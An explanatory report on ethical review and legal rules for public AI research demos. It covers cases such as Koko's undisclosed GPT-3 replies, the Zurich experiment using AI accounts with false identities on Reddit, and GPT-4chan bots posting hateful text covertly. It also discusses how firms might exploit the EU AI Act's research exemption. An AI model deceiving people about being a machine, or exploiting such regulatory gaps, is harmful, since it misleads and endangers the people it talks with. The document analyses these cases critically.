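The review covers a later decision to publish a demo only indirectly. The instructions ask applicants to consider who will be affected once the technology leaves the lab, and a team that already plans a demo could describe it. But teams often decide to build one after they have results, perhaps two years after receiving the grant. Under the original design, the panel looks at a project again only once a year, as part of the researchers' report to the funder. A demo can open and close between those reviews. The demo of Alpaca, a model from the same university, was online for just over a week. Alpaca was also so cheap to train that a team could do similar work without applying for a grant, and so without going through the review.

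Adding demos to such a scheme wouldn't be hard. The funder could require grantees to contact the panel before opening anything to the public, and the panel could then try a real system instead of reviewing a plan. The panel would still have no authority over people funded by other sources.

### Companies, and the Koko experiment

The Common Rule generally doesn't require a private company to send research on its users to an IRB unless a federal agency funds or regulates the work, though other laws, such as state privacy laws, may apply. In *Science in the Era of ChatGPT, Large Language Models and Generative AI*, Pournaras (2023) argues that the release of ChatGPT can be seen as research by OpenAI to learn from users' feedback. A university that did the same with a federal grant would at least have had to ask its IRB whether the Common Rule applied.

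Some companies set up their own review. Microsoft Research has run an ethics review programme since 2013, and Bernstein and colleagues took it as a model. Its reviewers consider how research affects communities and societies as well as individuals, so they look at many projects that a university IRB would send back. Bernstein and colleagues call this broad view "unfortunately rare". Having such a programme doesn't guarantee that a company will review every public experiment in the same way. Microsoft released Tay three years after the programme began, and Peter Lee's account of the preparations mentions no ethics review.

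Internal reviewers have some advantages over an IRB. They can see the system and the logs, and they know the engineers. But they work for the organisation whose launch they may have to delay, and outsiders can't check whether they ever delay one.

Koko, a nonprofit service where volunteers send supportive messages to people in distress, had an advisory board but apparently no ethics review. The psychologist John Grohol describes the case in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* (2023). On 6 January 2023, Koko's co-founder Robert Morris announced on Twitter that the service had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to help about 4,000 people. Volunteers could have the model draft a reply and then supervise what was sent, and they used it for about 30,000 messages. People rated these messages significantly higher than those volunteers wrote alone, and response times fell by half. Koko withdrew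 the feature anyway. Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned a machine had helped, because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty".

Morris defended the experiment by saying the feature was opt-in, everyone knew about it and nobody was chatting with the AI directly. But the opt-in was for the volunteers. The people asking for help received messages labeled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Grohol rightly argues that a label on a message someone has already received is not consent, and he objects that this one didn't explain what the bot was or how to refuse it.

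If the Common Rule had applied, Koko would probably have needed IRB review. It compared two ways of writing messages, collected ratings from the people who received them, and announced its findings publicly. The exemption for benign interventions would have been hard to claim, since the people asking for help hadn't agreed beforehand and some were presumably in distress. But the rule applies only with a federal connection, and Grohol's account doesn't mention one, so his complaint that Koko should have gone to an IRB is stronger as an ethical argument than as a legal one.

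An IRB might well have allowed a version of the experiment. Volunteers read the drafts, so the system had more supervision than most chatbots, and faster replies matter to someone in distress. An obvious change would have been to ask people, before they requested help, whether they minded a machine drafting part of the answer. Asking might have weakened the result, given how people reacted when they found out, but their reaction was also worth studying.

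According to Morris, Koko's advisory board was going to discuss guidelines for future work, including IRB approval. The board included a Harvard psychologist and a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health. Koko evidently had access to experts, but nothing obliged it to consult them before the experiment. Grohol thinks the public would probably never have heard of the experiment if Morris hadn't been proud of it.

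### A committee that could only advise

Researchers at the University of Zurich submitted their Reddit experiment to an ethics committee. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They wanted to know how persuasive the comments would be, and they didn't tell anyone on the forum about the experiment. Some accounts claimed specific identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

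The faculty's committee had examined the plans in the spring of 2024 and found the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their method better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The committee's opinions were not binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling participants, although the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The forum's moderators later complained that the team had also switched to tailoring arguments to each user's personal details without going back to the committee.

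The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers then decided not to publish their results. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and contact online communities before researchers experiment on them.

This was a covert field experiment, not a demo, but it is a warning about review. An American IRB with authority over the study could have refused to approve it. The Common Rule also requires IRBs to have procedures to stop researchers from changing an approved study without permission, except to remove an immediate danger.

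That requirement would be awkward for demos such as Delphi, which change all the time. A lab under an IRB could block a dangerous answer at once, but it would need approval before trying a new model on visitors. One reviewer can approve a minor change without a meeting. A good compromise would be to agree in advance which kinds of update the team may make by itself.

### What conferences ask for

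Computational linguistics conferences have tracks for papers about working systems, and some push researchers to put those systems online. ACL 2026's *System Demonstrations*, the call for papers from the field's main conference, requires a link to either a live demo website or a package that reviewers can install. The organisers reject papers without a link before review, unless the authors can explain why they can't provide one, for example because the system needs special hardware. EACL 2027's *Systems Demonstrations Track*, the European conference's call, has the same rule and describes it as "a strict requirement enforced this year".

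This lets reviewers check that the system works, which is good for science. Neither conference requires the website to be open to everybody, so a team could presumably give reviewers a password. But both say that publicly available systems are "of special interest", and an open page is the simplest way to satisfy the rule. A package avoids the need for a website but may mean releasing the model's weights.

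EACL also rejects papers that offer no evidence of the system's quality or usefulness. It accepts usage statistics as evidence, so a team whose demo has had 20,000 visitors by the deadline can cite that number. Teams can use benchmark results or a small user study instead, but the rule still rewards them for opening a demo early and advertising it.

Other conferences ask for less. The *Call for Demonstration & Resource Papers* for CHIIR 2026, a conference on how people search for information, asks for a short video and encourages, but doesn't require, a link to the demo. EMNLP 2025's *Call for System Demonstrations* requires an author to show the system live at the conference, so someone from the team is there if it goes wrong. ACL and EACL also require a live demonstration by an author.

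ACL and EACL treat ethics in almost the same way. Authors must follow a professional code of ethics and get extra space for an optional ethics statement. However, the organisers will not accept a paper that uses sensitive data or tackles a sensitive task without discussing the issues. Reviewers can flag a paper for an ethics committee, which may accept it on condition that the authors address its concerns. The committee then checks the final version.

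Conference review has much less power over the demo than over the paper. ACL gives authors eight questions to answer, including what is new about the system, who it is for and how it is licensed. None covers whether the demo has a filter, what it records or when it will close. A team could describe its system's architecture in detail without mentioning that the demo keeps everything visitors type, unless a reviewer thought to ask.

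The ethics committee's decision also comes late. For ACL 2026, authors had to submit their links by 27 February and learned the decision on 24 April. If a team used an open website, strangers could have been trying its system for eight weeks before the team heard of any ethical objection. If the committee then rejected the paper, the authors would lose a publication but could leave the website up.

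## How does the law treat a research demo?

A regulator, unlike a conference, may be able to order a demo offline. Calling a system a "demo" or "preview" has very little effect on whether a regulator has authority over it. Under the EU's AI Act, that depends mainly on whether someone supplies the system commercially and whether it exists only for research. Under new laws in California and New York, it depends mainly on how much computing went into the model.

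### What the EU AI Act leaves out

Most of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A university can have duties under it, because a "provider" may be any person or body that develops a system and releases it under its own name, even for free. The Act also covers foreign providers whose system's output is used in the EU, so a lab in California has to consider it if people in Paris can open its demo.

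Article 2 excludes research in two ways, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, shows:

- **The sole-purpose exclusion, Article 2(6).** The Act does not apply to systems or models that someone develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Their output is excluded too.
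- **The pre-release exclusion, Article 2(8).** The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service. Testing in real-world conditions falls outside this exclusion.

A system whose sole purpose is research stays excluded from the AI Act for as long as it serves only research. The exclusion for pre-release research ends when the system is released, but companies can use it too. The explanatory text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development* also applies it to "product-oriented research".

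Both exclusions rely on terms with special meanings:

| Term | Meaning in the Act |
|---|---|
| Making available on the market | Supplying a system for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free |
| Placing on the market | Doing this for the first time |
| Putting into service | Supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer, or for the provider's own use, for its intended purpose |
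| Deployer | A person or body using a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes |

### Where does a free university demo fall?

A university group that opens its chatbot to everyone in the EU, free and without an account, has placed it on the market only if the group is acting commercially. It could be doing so even though it is part of a university and charges nothing. Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general guide to product rules, nonprofits can act commercially, depending on how regularly they supply something and what they intend. A group that wants readers of its paper to try the model is probably not acting commercially. The answer is less clear if a company pays for the servers and gets the logs.

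"Putting into service" is harder to rule out, because its definition doesn't mention commerce. A visitor asking about their own painkiller is not a deployer, but a nurse asking on behalf of a patient might be. The university's running of the chatbot could also count as "own use", though that seems an odd way to describe strangers' conversations with it.

If the group has put its chatbot into service, it needs the sole-purpose exclusion. Its own web page is evidence of whether the chatbot is only for research, since the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's instructions and promotional material. "Help us find out where this model fails" supports that claim, while "Get answers to your health questions" undermines it. Meta would have had trouble making this claim for Galactica because of how it advertised the demo.

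The exception for real-world testing is also hard to apply to demos. The Act defines such testing as temporary, outside a laboratory, and meant both to gather reliable data and to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An open demo takes place outside a laboratory, but a team using one to collect bad translations is not really checking whether the system complies with the Act. Read literally, the definition therefore excludes most demos. A regulator could reply that the exception is meant to cover precisely this kind of public trial of an unfinished system.

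That dispute matters most for high-risk systems, such as software that grades students. Article 60 lets providers test these on the public before release, under conditions that include:

- a testing plan approved by the national authority, whose silence for 30 days normally counts as approval
- a limit of six months, with one possible extension of six more
- informed consent, dated and documented, with a copy for each participant
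- a right to withdraw at any time and have personal data deleted
- qualified people overseeing the test, and outputs that they can reverse or disregard

An anonymous web page with a tick-box would fall far short of these conditions. They resemble what research ethicists ask for, but they protect people only from a narrow class of systems, which usually doesn't include general chatbots.

Specialists disagree about how much research the Act covers. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the Act's duties could apply in many more cases than AI researchers realise, and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) gives a similar warning. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a system that never leaves the laboratory is exempt, but a diagnostic system used in routine patient care is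 not. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a system built for practical use and later used only for research, because research may have to be its "sole purpose" from the start. EU law also has no common definition of scientific research.

On the most plausible reading, a free, non-commercial demo stays outside the Act if its page presents it only as research. But a university that also offers the demo as a useful tool should not count on this.

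### Does the exemption invite evasion?

Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, criticised the exemption in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. She argued that the proposal overlooked how far research now crosses disciplines and brings public and private bodies together, according to Aalborg University's announcement of a talk she gave, *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023). In the title of her paper, she asks whether the exemption is a mechanism for "regulatory arbitrage", or arranging one's affairs to fall under the lightest rules.

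For example, a company could give a university money and a model, the university could put the chatbot online as a research demo, and the company could use the logs to improve a product. Each partner could describe its own part truthfully, and visitors would get none of the Act's protections.

This manoeuvre has limits. The word "sole" should disqualify a demo that also serves product development, and the company has to comply once it sells the result. But the pre-release exclusion has no such word, so the company could rely on that instead. People will also have used the least tested version before the company has to comply.

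Mollen cites Colonna for the broader claim that the Act frees real-world AI research from many demands. The wording of Article 2 partly supports this. The exception for real-world testing applies only to the pre-release exclusion, so a team could argue that it may try a system built purely for science on the public without following Article 60. Even a team running a covert study like the one on Reddit might make this argument. Under Recital 25, in the AI Act Explorer, researchers should follow recognised ethical standards "in any event", but recitals only help interpret the law and don't create duties by themselves.

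### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

For an ordinary chatbot covered by the Act, the duties are fairly light. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. A page titled "Try our chatbot" probably needs no further notice. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them, as far as is technically feasible. Alpaca's watermark was an early attempt at such marking.

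Publishing the system under an open-source licence does not remove these duties. The Act exempts much open-source AI, but not systems that fall under Article 50 or Article 5's list of banned practices.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), did not touch the two research exclusions. AI Act Explorer's *Article 2* prints the old and new wording side by side, and Articles 2(6) and 2(8) are the same in both. Other changes in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do affect demos:

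- Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 got four more months to start marking their output. That period ended on 2 December.
- The main duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
- Providers of AI in regulated products can now use the Article 60 testing procedure too.
- A new ban covers systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

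The ban, which took effect this month, is the most important of these for image-generator demos. It applies even to systems not designed to make such pictures, if the pictures are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the safeguards are inadequate. The recitals suggest that providers who keep control through a web interface could follow up reports of misuse, which a demo team can do. The sole-purpose exclusion exempts a system from the whole Act, including this ban. National criminal law still applies, so a lab would be very unwise to rely on that exemption.

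### What may a team do with chat logs?

The research exclusions do not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers chat logs whenever someone could reasonably identify a person from them, so removing names may not be enough to exempt them.

A team first needs a legal ground for keeping the logs, such as consent. A public university can often rely on its public task instead, and a company or private institute on its "legitimate interests", as AI2 does. Visitors must be able to learn who is keeping their data, why and for how long.

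The GDPR gives research several advantages. A team that collected logs to fix bugs may generally study them later, because the law presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose, but the team should tell visitors about the new use. It may keep the data longer than usual. It can also refuse deletion requests that would seriously impair the research. In return, it has to use safeguards, such as replacing names with codes and keeping no more data than the study needs. Companies can claim these advantages too, because research under the GDPR's recitals includes privately funded work and technological development.

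The law gives stricter protection to data about health, religion, sexuality and some other subjects. A visitor who mentions a prescription has supplied health data, so the team needs either explicit consent or a national or EU law that allows the research. "By using this demo you accept our terms" is not explicit consent. If someone pastes her sister's medical letter into a translation demo, the team cannot rely on the sister's consent. It may not have to find and inform the sister if that would take disproportionate effort, but it still needs a lawful basis for keeping her diagnosis. Deleting such letters is safest.

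The Omnibus also added Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets providers of ordinary AI systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. This might help a team like Delphi's, which picked out queries about race and gender. But the team could not publish the queries as a dataset, because it may not give anyone else access to the data and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. A team whose demo is outside the Act probably can't use this permission and would have to rely on the GDPR's research rules.

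### Who pays if someone gets hurt?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. Damage includes physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and lost property or data, but not offence.

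The directive largely leaves out non-commercial software. It expressly excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It has no such express exclusion for a university's closed-source demo, but its definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service" both require commercial activity, unlike the AI Act's. The university should therefore escape liability, though it may have to prove that it was not acting commercially.

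Collecting data could weaken that defence. The directive's recitals treat supplying software in exchange for personal data as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. WildChat's offer of free access in return for transcripts looks like such an exchange, even though its purpose was academic. Courts have not yet decided whether to treat a research project this way.

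It is also unclear whether bad advice can make a chatbot a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's recitals likewise say that information is not a product. A company could use this to defend a chatbot that gives dangerous advice about painkillers. An injured user could reply that a chatbot is software whose function is to produce answers, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. The user's argument seems better, but it is untested.

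If the directive applies, a "use at your own risk" notice cannot exclude liability. If it doesn't, the injured person can still sue under national law, usually by showing that the team was negligent. A team that never tested a health chatbot on questions about medicines would have a weak defence against such a claim.

### California and New York

The US has no general equivalent of the AI Act. The Common Rule covers some research on people, and ordinary negligence and consumer law apply to demos. California and New York have added laws for developers of the largest models. The texts below are from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act.

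| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, with affiliates | The same |
| Universities | No exception in the definitions or the transparency duties | Exception for academic research at accredited institutions in the state |
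| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

Both laws define "deploy", in the same words, as giving a third party access to a frontier model for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition applies regardless of payment or commercial purpose, so in this respect it is wider than the AI Act's concept of placing on the market. But access does not count as deployment if its "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model.

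A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved. A system card can contain all of this. These laws set a deadline, unlike the voluntary promises in dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a company now opened a model above the threshold to the public and published its card 22 days later, it would probably break SB 53, whatever it called the release.

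The company's best defence would be that the release was mainly for evaluation. This would be convincing for a test with 1,000 selected users who report failures. It would be much weaker for a free app open to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom use it to get something done. But neither law defines "primary purpose", so a company that collects feedback from everyone could still make this defence.

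University demos fall far below the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model behind Alpaca was trained on about a trillion tokens, or roughly 4 × 10²² operations, and the threshold is about 2,400 times higher. A lab that builds on someone else's giant model is not normally covered by the law either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that those who only host, use or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

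New York's exception for universities is therefore mostly a precaution. It covers them only "to the extent" that they do academic research, so a university that sold access to a frontier model could not use it. It also covers only institutions in New York State, though the law applies to models that operate in the state.

The amendment to New York's RAISE Act narrowed the group with the heaviest duties. It replaced a test based on computing with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A small company that trains a frontier model now has to publish the basic report but not its risk assessments.

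These laws also address much larger harms than those of a typical demo. A "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm to one person who follows bad advice about a painkiller is far below that threshold. Under the RAISE Act, only the state's attorney general can sue.

### One chatbot, four releases

The table compares four hypothetical releases of the same general-purpose chatbot, about the size of Alpaca, in December 2026. Each release is available in the EU, and the developer keeps the conversations. The liability column applies to launches after 9 December.

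| Release | EU AI Act | EU product liability | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, invited testers | Very probably outside | Very probably outside | Outside: model too small |
| University, open to everyone | Probably outside if it is only for research, but disputed | Probably outside, less surely if access is in exchange for data | Outside: model too small |
| Company, free preview | Inside | Inside | Outside: model too small |
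| Company, paid | Inside | Inside | Outside: model too small |

The GDPR applies to all four. The universities and the company's researchers can use its research rules for genuine studies, but the company can't use them for running or advertising the service.

The university has the strongest case when it invites its testers. It hasn't released the chatbot in any ordinary sense, the testers know what they are doing, and it can keep a record of their consent. Opening the page to everyone changes the legal position little, although ethicists worry about this change most. The university then relies more on the sole-purpose exclusion and has to be more careful about what it advertises, but no rule in the AI Act depends on how many people visit a non-commercial demo.

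The law treats the same chatbot very differently when a company offers it for free and hopes to sell the finished version. The company is then acting commercially, so it has placed the chatbot on the market from the first day. It must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and mark the output as AI-generated. If it also developed the underlying model and that model counts as general-purpose, it must publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Calling the chatbot a "research preview" would not exempt the company, because the exclusion applies only when research is the sole purpose.

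Charging for a commercial demo changes very little under the AI Act or the liability directive, since both treat free and paid services alike. Paying customers get a clearer contract and can ask for their money back, but the difference is limited because EU consumer rules on digital services also protect many people who supply personal data instead of paying.

If the model were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the American column would change. Giving invited evaluators access would still not count as deployment, whoever ran the model. A company would need to publish a transparency report when it opened a free preview, as it would for a paid version. A university that opened such a model to everyone would also need one in California, but a university in New York doing academic research would not, even if its demo had as many visitors.

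## What precautions have been proposed for academic demos, and do they work?

Most university demos are unregulated, so visitors' safety depends largely on the precautions a team chooses to take. Researchers and nonprofits have published plenty of advice about these precautions, but very little evidence that they work.

### Eight steps for a chatbot demo

Dinan and colleagues give the most detailed advice written with demos in mind. Their 2021 framework for releasing chatbots has eight parts, and they apply it to an imaginary team that has trained a large chatbot on online conversations and wants to open a small demo.

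1. Intended use: The team states what the demo is for, such as collecting conversations with clear consent or showing the public what chatbots can and can't do. It also considers how else people might use the system.
2. Audience: The team decides how many people it wants to reach and considers what languages they speak and how much they know about AI. Tens of visitors call for different rules from millions.
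3. Envisioned impact: The team lists possible benefits and harms, starting with what happened to similar systems. One suggested exercise is to ask how a science fiction author would turn the research into a dystopian story.
4. Impact testing: The team measures how often the chatbot behaves badly, then tries the demo on a small group that roughly resembles the expected audience.
5. Outside views: Experts from other fields, and people the system might affect, look for problems that the researchers have missed.
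6. Policies: The team can admit only a small group above a certain age, put the page behind a password, and close it after a set number of people have used it. It can also shut out abusive users, or everyone if a new danger appears.
7. Transparency: A short notice tells visitors that they are talking to a machine, who is responsible for it, what it is for, what could go wrong and how to complain.
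8. Feedback: Users can report problems from the page, and the team uses their reports to improve the model.

Dinan and colleagues offer these steps as guidance and don't want them to block useful research except in extreme circumstances. Perhaps their best question, under the first step, is whether the team needs to release the model in the planned way to achieve its purpose. If the team only wants to show what the model does, a video or a page of unedited examples may be enough, although readers then can't choose their own inputs. To find out how strangers will use the model, the team has to let some of them try it.

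To help with the fourth step, Dinan and colleagues published a free set of automatic tests. The tests send a chatbot 180 prompts in each of four settings, including friendly chat and openly offensive messages. They then count the replies that at least one of three detectors flags as unsafe. For the larger of two early BlenderBot models, the detectors flagged 2.8% of replies to friendly chat and 28.3% of replies to offensive messages. For GPT-2, the figures were 12.8% and 40.6%. A team that tried only polite questions would therefore have badly underestimated the problem. Dinan and colleagues describe the tests as initial checks that can find faults but can't prove there are none.

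Even a trial group that resembles the expected audience can differ greatly from the people who eventually use the demo. Meta's small trial of BlenderBot 3 attracted few of the hostile users who arrived after the press coverage. A password helps more, because it lets the team decide when the audience changes.

For the seventh step, Dinan and colleagues recommend a few easy-to-read details instead of a full model card. They cite research in which medium-length privacy notices informed people best, since many people skim long ones. Some current demos, such as AI2's SUPP.AI and Iconary, fall well short of this advice. Their "Prototype" label doesn't describe what could go wrong, and AI2's privacy notice is far too long to serve as a short warning.

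### Google's decision not to open Meena

Google went further than any of these steps in January 2020, when it announced a chatbot called Meena but did not let the public try it. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) explained in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that safety and bias were still a challenge, so Google was "not currently releasing an external research demo".

Google measured Meena's quality by asking crowdworkers whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two questions, compared with 86% for people. Neither question concerned safety, so an offensive reply could still get full marks. MIT Technology Review called holding back the demo "probably a good thing" and reminded readers of Tay.

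Google's decision not to release a public demo of Meena protected people who would otherwise have tried it, but it also kept outsiders from checking Google's results. Dinan and colleagues point out that Google did not publish the model either, which made the experiments hard to reproduce. A password-protected demo for a few dozen outside researchers would have avoided much of this problem with little risk to the public.

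Adiwardana and Luong said that Google might release the trained model in the coming months to help other researchers, so Google was considering releasing the weights before opening a demo. People usually recommend the opposite order. For example, an interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests publishing the paper first, then a "playground" where people can try the system, and then the weights.

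The better order depends on whom the team is worried about. As with Galactica, closing off the demo mainly protects casual visitors, while withholding the weights hinders skilled people with bad intentions. Google's order makes sense for a chatbot that is rude but not very capable, but it would be a terrible idea for a tool that could help someone design a pathogen.

### The Partnership on AI's category for research

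The Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* gives developers a list of recommended practices based on the type of model and the type of release. One type of release is "Research Release", which covers models that developers release in a restricted manner to demonstrate research, including demos. Developers are to consider three questions:

- Is the release meant to showcase research, for example through a demo or an adapted version of an existing model?
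- Would commercial use require significant additional work?
- Does the model have limited functionality, performance and robustness compared with commercial equivalents?

A release can belong in the category if it meets any one of these three tests. Almost every academic demo meets the first, so the other two rarely matter.

The recommended practices depend heavily on the choice of category. The table compares the lists for "advanced" models, which include chatbots and image generators. "Minimum" marks practices that the Partnership on AI treats as a baseline, and "extra" marks those it recommends beyond the baseline.

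| Practice | Hosted access | Research release |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for new kinds of risk | Minimum | Extra |
| Testing by outsiders before release | Minimum | Not listed |
| User checks, rate limits and content filters | Minimum | Not listed |
| Terms or a licence forbidding harmful use | Minimum | Extra |
| Monitoring after release | Minimum | Minimum, "as appropriate" |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Minimum | Not listed |
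| Written criteria for suspending or retiring the model | Minimum | Not listed, though developers should consider retirement if problems arise |
| A feedback channel for users | Minimum | Not listed |

The lighter research list suits a model shared among researchers better than a public web page. A research licence can set terms for how another laboratory uses a downloaded model, but it doesn't help a visitor who asks a chatbot about a painkiller. The filter and the feedback channel, which are missing from that list, would help the visitor more.

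A public chat page also fits the Partnership on AI's definition of hosted access, since visitors use the model through a controlled interface and never possess it. Under the guidance, developers who can't decide between two types of model should pick the more capable one, but there is no similar rule for types of release. A sensible rule would be to follow the hosted-access list whenever strangers can use the system. The guidance also excludes "small-scale individual projects" from the research category, so a student working alone may not fit that category.

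The test of limited functionality is much less useful than it was when academic chatbots were usually far worse than commercial ones. Alpaca had already made that gap less certain in 2023. Today a small team can put a web page in front of a strong open-weight model, or send visitors' questions to a commercial one, and the demo can do nearly everything the underlying model can.

A demo built on a very capable model may still have limited robustness, because further training may have weakened the model's safeguards or the team may have no one to watch for abuse. The Partnership on AI's third test groups functionality, performance and robustness together, as if a research system would lack all three. A demo with a very capable model and poor safeguards needs stricter controls than one with a weak model, yet its poor robustness can help it qualify for the lighter list of precautions. It would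 be better to assess separately what the system can do and how thoroughly anyone has tested it.

### GPT-4chan: enforcement by peers

In June 2022 AI researchers tried to discipline Yannic Kilcher, a fellow AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, who had ignored most of this advice. He had further trained an open language model called GPT-J on posts from a 4chan message board known for racism and misogyny. He named the result GPT-4chan and described it as "the most horrible model on the internet".

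On 3 June he released a video about the project, a website where anyone could talk to the model, the trained model and the code to run it on a server (The Gradient, 2022). Bots using the model had already written more than 30,000 posts on the same 4chan board over a few days, without revealing that they were bots. The project therefore combined a public demo, a release of weights and a covert field experiment.

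The demo produced hateful text with little provocation. The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022) quotes a user who tried it four times with harmless tweets. One reply consisted of a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. In the model card, Kilcher had warned of this and strongly recommended against deploying the model without strict limits on the "scope, impact, and duration" of its use.

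Hugging Face, which hosted the model, improvised its response. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, drew attention to the model on the day of the video. According to *The worst AI ever*, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that after much internal debate it had decided to leave the model up, because Kilcher had given clear warnings and the page's button for trying the model was disabled. On 7 June the company hurriedly introduced gated access. Fortune (2022) reports that Delangue called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate". Soon afterwards Hugging Face blocked access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

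Kilcher had at least contacted Hugging Face before the release, but its gating feature wasn't ready. One of the company's employees later wrote that Hugging Face should probably have asked him to wait. The Gradient argues that he could have restricted access himself by asking researchers to email him, as he did for the records of the bots' conversations.

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated an open letter, "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan", which hundreds of researchers and developers signed, including Dinan. The signatories accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but they objected to Kilcher's use of the model to post hateful messages deceptively. They also acknowledged that the field lacked shared norms for releasing models.

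Kilcher told The Verge that the project was a "prank" and that users of this board expected both bots and very bad language. He repeatedly asked critics for a concrete example of harm, and said people could do the same things with existing models. He also pointed out that he had withheld the code for the bots, which he considered the hard part. According to Fortune, he thought the experiment had started a useful discussion about how people interact with bots.

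His defence is partly fair, since nobody had identified a particular victim and hateful posts were common on that board before the bots arrived, though the bots added tens of thousands of posts in a few days. But The Gradient compares his request for proof to releasing a toolkit for malicious software and pointing out a few days later that nobody has shown any damage. Oakden-Rayner's objection, also hard to answer, was that many of the board's users were teenagers and that no ethics board would let researchers expose them to such material without their knowledge.

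Kilcher also stressed that he was a YouTuber, not a university. This is a poor moral defence, since the posts affected readers the same way whoever was responsible. But it does point to a gap in oversight, because he had no university ethics board to answer to.

Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* criticised the letter as "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" against a single independent researcher. This objection has some merit because an individual has no press office and much less power than the companies that employed some of the signatories. Critics also suffered for speaking publicly. Oakden-Rayner received a stream of transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned.

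The letter came too late to protect people. It appeared 18 days after the release, when Hugging Face had already blocked the model and copies were circulating. It may have discouraged others from trying something similar, but that's hard to know. Before the letter appeared, Kilcher had already told The Verge that he would focus on projects with a more positive outcome for the community. Hugging Face's decision to block the model had a more direct effect, but even that took days.

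### What can each control do?

A team that wants to avoid such improvisation can choose its controls before opening a demo. The table lists eight common ones.

| Control | What it helps prevent | Cost to a small lab | Cost to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated access | Casual, underage and anonymous use | Somebody has to read applications | Fewer organic users; unexpected contributors stay out |
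| Cap on users | Widespread harm and large bills | Very little | Rare failures stay hidden |
| Rate limit | Mass production of spam or abuse | Very little on many hosts | Can cut off long conversations |
| Content filter | Some offensive or dangerous replies | Setting up, tuning and checking mistakes | Visitors test the filter as well as the model |
| Short log retention | Large leaks of personal details | Analysis has to happen quickly | Others can't recheck the raw data |
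| Named contact | Known faults that nobody repairs | Somebody has to answer | None |
| End date | Abandoned demos with old software | Very little | Later readers can't try the system |
| Shutdown conditions | Slow or self-serving decisions | Planning and regular checks | A useful study may end early |

**Gated access** works only if it is in place from the start. Hugging Face's gate for GPT-4chan did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. A demo is easier to control because a team can close it to the public at any time, but admitted users may share a password. Reading applications also takes time, as Dinan and colleagues warn, especially if each applicant sends a detailed plan.

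Deciding whom to admit is also difficult. Solaiman and colleagues point out that choosing people by their expertise may exclude someone whose contribution nobody foresaw. If Meta had admitted only language-model specialists to Galactica, it might have missed Michael Black's questions about models of the human body.

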